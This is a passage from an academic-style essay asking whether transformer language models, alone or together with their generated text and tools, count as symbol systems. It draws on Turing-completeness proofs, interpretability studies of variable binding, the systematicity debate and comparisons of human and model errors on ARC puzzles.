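At step 4 the machine is back on square 6 and must read the symbol there. Attention finds the latest earlier step on that square, step 2, and retrieves the 0. If the machine later returns to square 5, attention will retrieve the 0 from step 3, not the older 1 from step 1. In the proof, one layer applies the machine's rules, the next computes the machine's current square from all the moves so far, and a third looks up the symbol. The record in this proof consists of vectors, but Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea with ordinary tokens.

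Pérez and colleagues assumed unlimited precision, which they needed to represent positions in a record of any length, and they pointed out that their transformers are no longer universal with fixed precision. They also assumed hard attention, which takes everything from the best match, whereas real models use a graded form called softmax attention.

Later proofs need fewer of these idealisations. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved universality for softmax attention, though their construction takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves universality for a network with a fixed total number of bits. The network needs only a long enough context window (the text it can read at once), which must grow with the memory the computation uses, not with its running time.

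Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, combined softmax attention with low precision. In their construction, the network has to grow only with the logarithm of the time limit. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Precision is therefore a much smaller obstacle for transformers than for Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which store a whole tape in two numbers.

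### Whether the text is a memory

In these proofs, the text serves as the tape. It also limits the effect of noise, because each pass ends with the choice of one token from a finite list, so a small numerical error usually does not change what the model writes. But in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, errors grow with every symbol that the network removes from a stack.

Newell's definition requires a memory whose structures can change independently. A transformer normally can't erase what it has written, but the record of the Turing machine shows that it doesn't need to erase anything to meet this requirement. Adding "the door is now open" to a text has the same effect as rewriting the record of the door, as long as readers know to use the latest entry, and it leaves the record of the door's colour unchanged.

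The context window is finite, but so is a laptop's memory, and a model can use its window efficiently. Brösamle and Eckstein studied models that stop from time to time, summarise their work and continue from the summary alone, so the window has to hold only what the computation currently needs. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying digits and backing up after contradictions. Small models that used summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text passed a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

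Researchers have also tested the idea on models not trained for this purpose. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) pointed out that a deterministic model that reads only texts of bounded length is a finite automaton, but showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B could simulate a universal Turing machine when given an external memory and a set of prompts, without any change to its weights. This first demonstration relied on conventional software to parse the model's output, so some of the computation took place outside the model.

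In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did without the parser. They translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two at the end. They then wrote a single prompt that makes another Google model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, apply every rule correctly. The prompt serves as a program and the string as a memory.

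This is stronger evidence than a theorem about ideal weights, because the weights came from ordinary training. But people don't normally use a language model this way. The model reads at the front of a string while its output goes to the far end, and an outside loop moves the reading window along. The demonstration shows that a trained network can serve as the control of a universal machine, but not that a model works like one when it solves an ordinary problem.

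The text is outside the network but can arguably be counted as part of the system's own memory. Newell and colleagues counted memory as part of a symbol system, and without its memory a computer's processor would also be a finite automaton. The computer that runs a language model stores both the weights and the text, so there is no obvious reason to include one and leave out the other.

### How attention retrieves by content

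In Newell's later account, a symbol gives access to a structure elsewhere in memory. Attention does this by comparing vectors. From the vector at the current position, the model computes a query, q. Each position j that the model can attend to has a key, kⱼ, which the model compares with the query, and a value, vⱼ, which contains the information to pass on. The result is a weighted average of the values:

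output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ)

The dot product q·kⱼ is large when the query and the key match. (Real models also divide it by a constant.) Suppose a text describes a red box and a green lid, and the model must retrieve the colour of the box. For illustration, let the query be (2, 0), the key for the box (3, 0) and the key for the lid (0, 3). The dot products are 6 and 0. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, the box gets about 403/404 of the weight, and the model retrieves red with only a trace of green.

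If the text also has 1,000 irrelevant positions with a dot product of 0, the box's share falls to about 29%. The model can restore it to 99% by raising the dot product for the box to 12. Retrieval with softmax attention is therefore approximate, and a longer text requires a larger dot product for the matching position. Hard attention avoids this problem, which makes it convenient in proofs.

Attention can provide distal access, since Newell and colleagues allowed a symbol to provide access through a search, and Soar's productions also retrieve by matching. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares attention to the memory addressing of symbolic computing. But every transformer has attention, even one with random weights, so the important question is whether trained models use it to handle variables, which stand for whatever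 currently fills a role.

### Variables inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a language model with public weights. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third. The pattern was either ABA, where the last word repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. For instance, after "cup moon cup" and "fish tree fish", "lamp road" should continue with "lamp". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. It completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

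Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which carry out separate retrievals side by side. Yang and colleagues traced the model's answers to three groups of heads:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words in an example and represent each by its role, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the roles in the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
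- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that has this role in the current example.

They compare the work of the retrieval heads to dereferencing, in which a program follows a pointer to the data stored at that location.

Yang and colleagues' main test resembles the one the strict reading calls for. "Cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup" both end in "cup", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied the output of particular heads from one case into the other, and the model shifted towards the answer that fits the other pattern. This would not have happened if those heads represented only the word. They also switched off the most influential heads in each group, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the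 probability as much.

The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the first two groups of heads also preserved traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why subject matter sometimes affects a model's reasoning, as it does people's. The copying experiments used only 20 prompts at a time, and the task is about the simplest that needs variables. Even so, the result counts against the view that a language model only has associations between words.

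It is less clear how widely models can reuse such mechanisms. Griffiths and colleagues describe a group of attention heads that identifies who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The group stops working after small changes to the syntax, though models also use some of its components in other tasks.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated where the variables come from. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then changed the vector z at the word that reveals the pattern:

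z becomes z − e_A + e_B

Here e_A and e_B are the averages of that vector over many ABA and ABB examples. If the network represents the role separately from the word, this should switch its answer to the one the other pattern requires. Li and Webb use the term "flip rate" for the proportion of answers that switch.

| What varied in training | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
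| Vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

In the last row, when every token always had the same role in training, the networks still completed new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but without a separate variable for the role. When Li and Webb exchanged the tokens' roles, the networks with small vocabularies failed. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of variables unless the test breaks the associations that a network could have learned.

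A plain feedforward network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. Newell's definition excludes such networks, so a high flip rate is evidence only of a variable that affects the answer, which is one part of a symbol system. Li and Webb's transformers lacked two of the three groups of heads in Llama3-70B. They identified the pattern with symbol abstraction heads, but applied it by gradually rotating their vectors until the right word was in the part that determines the output. Similar behaviour can therefore come from a mechanism that looks like following a pointer or from one that doesn't.

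### Systematic behaviour and its explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks give no reason to expect systematicity, the ability of anyone who understands "John loves Mary" to understand "Mary loves John". Griffiths and colleagues reply that modern networks now do things that once seemed to require symbols. These networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Trained networks can also learn new rules from a few examples, though language models can do this only after training on trillions of words, compared with roughly 10 to 100 million for a person.

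Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind. They still think symbols help describe the problems that minds solve, because networks acquire these abilities by training on language, computer code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure. But they think neural networks may better explain how minds solve those problems. They leave open the possibility that networks succeed by implementing symbols, as the experiments on Llama3-70B suggest.

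Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that the challenge is to explain why minds are systematic, not to reproduce their behaviour. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and use them all correctly. But if every speaker has exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why nobody has only three, whereas a grammar with two names and one relation does, because it generates all four. A symbolic system could lack bRa, but only if a special restriction were added to its grammar.

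They also tested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It learns miniature languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 new phrases and varied which words stood for which colours. It interpreted 51 phrases correctly whatever the colours, and 25 incorrectly every time. It could repeat a disc between two and eight times, as in its training, but not once or nine times. When they trained a version without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

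These are serious failures for a network that was supposed to be systematic, but they are not evidence about current language models, which learn from far more varied material. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention only one language model score, GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, from 2023. A more recent comparison uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* that people solve an average of 59.9% of the 400 training puzzles in ARC's first version on a single attempt. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, solves 80.6%, and the best models are close to the maximum.

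The demand for an explanation does not depend on these scores. Li and Webb's experiments provide part of one. A network trained on few words and patterns can learn a separate association for each, but this becomes less workable as the training data become more diverse, and the network then tends to learn variables. This explains why a network would become systematic without anyone designing it to be. It does not guarantee that every network will, and Goodale and Mascarenhas want a theory on which minds with gaps in their systematicity would be surprising. A theory of training could make such minds surprising if it predicted how much diversity a network needs to become systematic.

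### Programs that reproduce mistakes

LeGris and colleagues used ARC to compare the mistakes of people and models. Their human data came from more than 1,700 participants. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept a changed program only if it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing for a cell or two of error in larger grids. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

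Excluding slips and copied grids, such programs accounted for 49% of people's wrong answers and 52% to 63% of the models'. For both people and models, the programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles with solutions written by hand, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct program, while those the same method produced for correct answers were 5% shorter. The most common mistake for both people and models was to base a choice on the wrong feature, as in the example with the rightmost shape.

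Newell and Simon supported the necessity claim with programs that matched how people solve problems. Programs now describe neural networks' errors at least as well as they describe people's. Anyone who takes a good match as evidence that people are symbol systems should draw the same conclusion about the networks, or explain what additional evidence there is for people.

The match is limited evidence for either. A program can reproduce an answer without resembling the process behind it, and LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for each human error they could reproduce. They found no program for about half of the human errors. Different puzzles were also difficult for people and for models. People's success rates correlated with a model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. People and models may therefore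 search for a rule in different ways even when their mistakes are described similarly.

### Three verdicts

Language models reason well although they consist of weights and vectors, but they refute the necessity claim only if the system that reasons is not a symbol system. A single pass through a network probably isn't one, but it is also too limited for general intelligence, since it almost certainly can't solve some simple serial problems at every length. The models that do best on such problems write out their work. A generally intelligent network that wrote nothing and had no separable variables inside would be a clearer refutation. A model that reasoned by passing vectors to itself, with no words, would be harder to judge, because researchers would have to find out whether parts of those vectors could change independently and serve as instructions.

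Others would say the networks implement symbol systems internally. The experiments on Llama3-70B support this view for variables and retrieval, and the mechanisms found there would probably count as an implementation in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. They would not count in Smolensky's sense, because the traces of particular words may affect the answer in ways that only the vectors explain. Newell's definition also requires the system to carry out stored instructions of any length, which a fixed number of layers can't do. So far, the evidence from inside networks supports symbol-like mechanisms for particular tasks, but not a complete symbol system.

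The verdict that best fits the evidence is that a language model becomes a symbol system together with the text and tools that it uses:

| Function | The network in one pass | The network with its text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | fixed weights and temporary activity | text that it can add to and summarise |
| Symbols | variables, at least in some tasks | words and labels that lead attention to earlier passages |
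| Operations | transforms its input but keeps no result | writes new text on the basis of old |
| Interpretation | only as many steps as its layers allow | follows instructions in the text, including its own |

This makes the test with the coloured keys easy to apply, since anyone can change "left" to "right" in the prompt and see whether only the response to red changes. This also explains why a model does better when it writes more. LeGris and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, with the same weights, at three settings for how much it reasons before it answers. The model solved 25% of the ARC puzzles at the lowest setting, 51% at the middle one and 72% at the highest.

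Tools extend the same arrangement. A model that can edit files has a memory it can overwrite, and one that can run programs can write a procedure, have a computer execute it exactly, and use the result to write a better one. This doesn't mean that any device would become a symbol system if someone connected it to a computer, because a thermostat connected to a laptop still can't write a program for the laptop to run.

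A more serious objection is that the written steps may not do what they appear to do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* cites findings that models improve even when the examples in their prompts contain incorrect reasoning. In such cases, the extra tokens may help mainly by giving the network more passes to compute, while the important information stays in its vectors. Researchers can check this by altering one written step and seeing whether the later steps change as its content requires. If they don't, the network is not relying on the text as its memory, and the case for calling the whole arrangement a symbol system is weaker. Gemini passes a version of this test when it simulates a Turing machine, because each rule it applies depends on the symbols in front of it.

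If the third verdict is right, language models are not counterexamples to the necessity claim, but they give little support to the kind of architecture Newell built. In Soar, the knowledge that determines the next step consists of productions that researchers can read and change individually. In a language model, most of the corresponding knowledge is in the weights, and researchers have so far described only small parts of it in terms of symbols.
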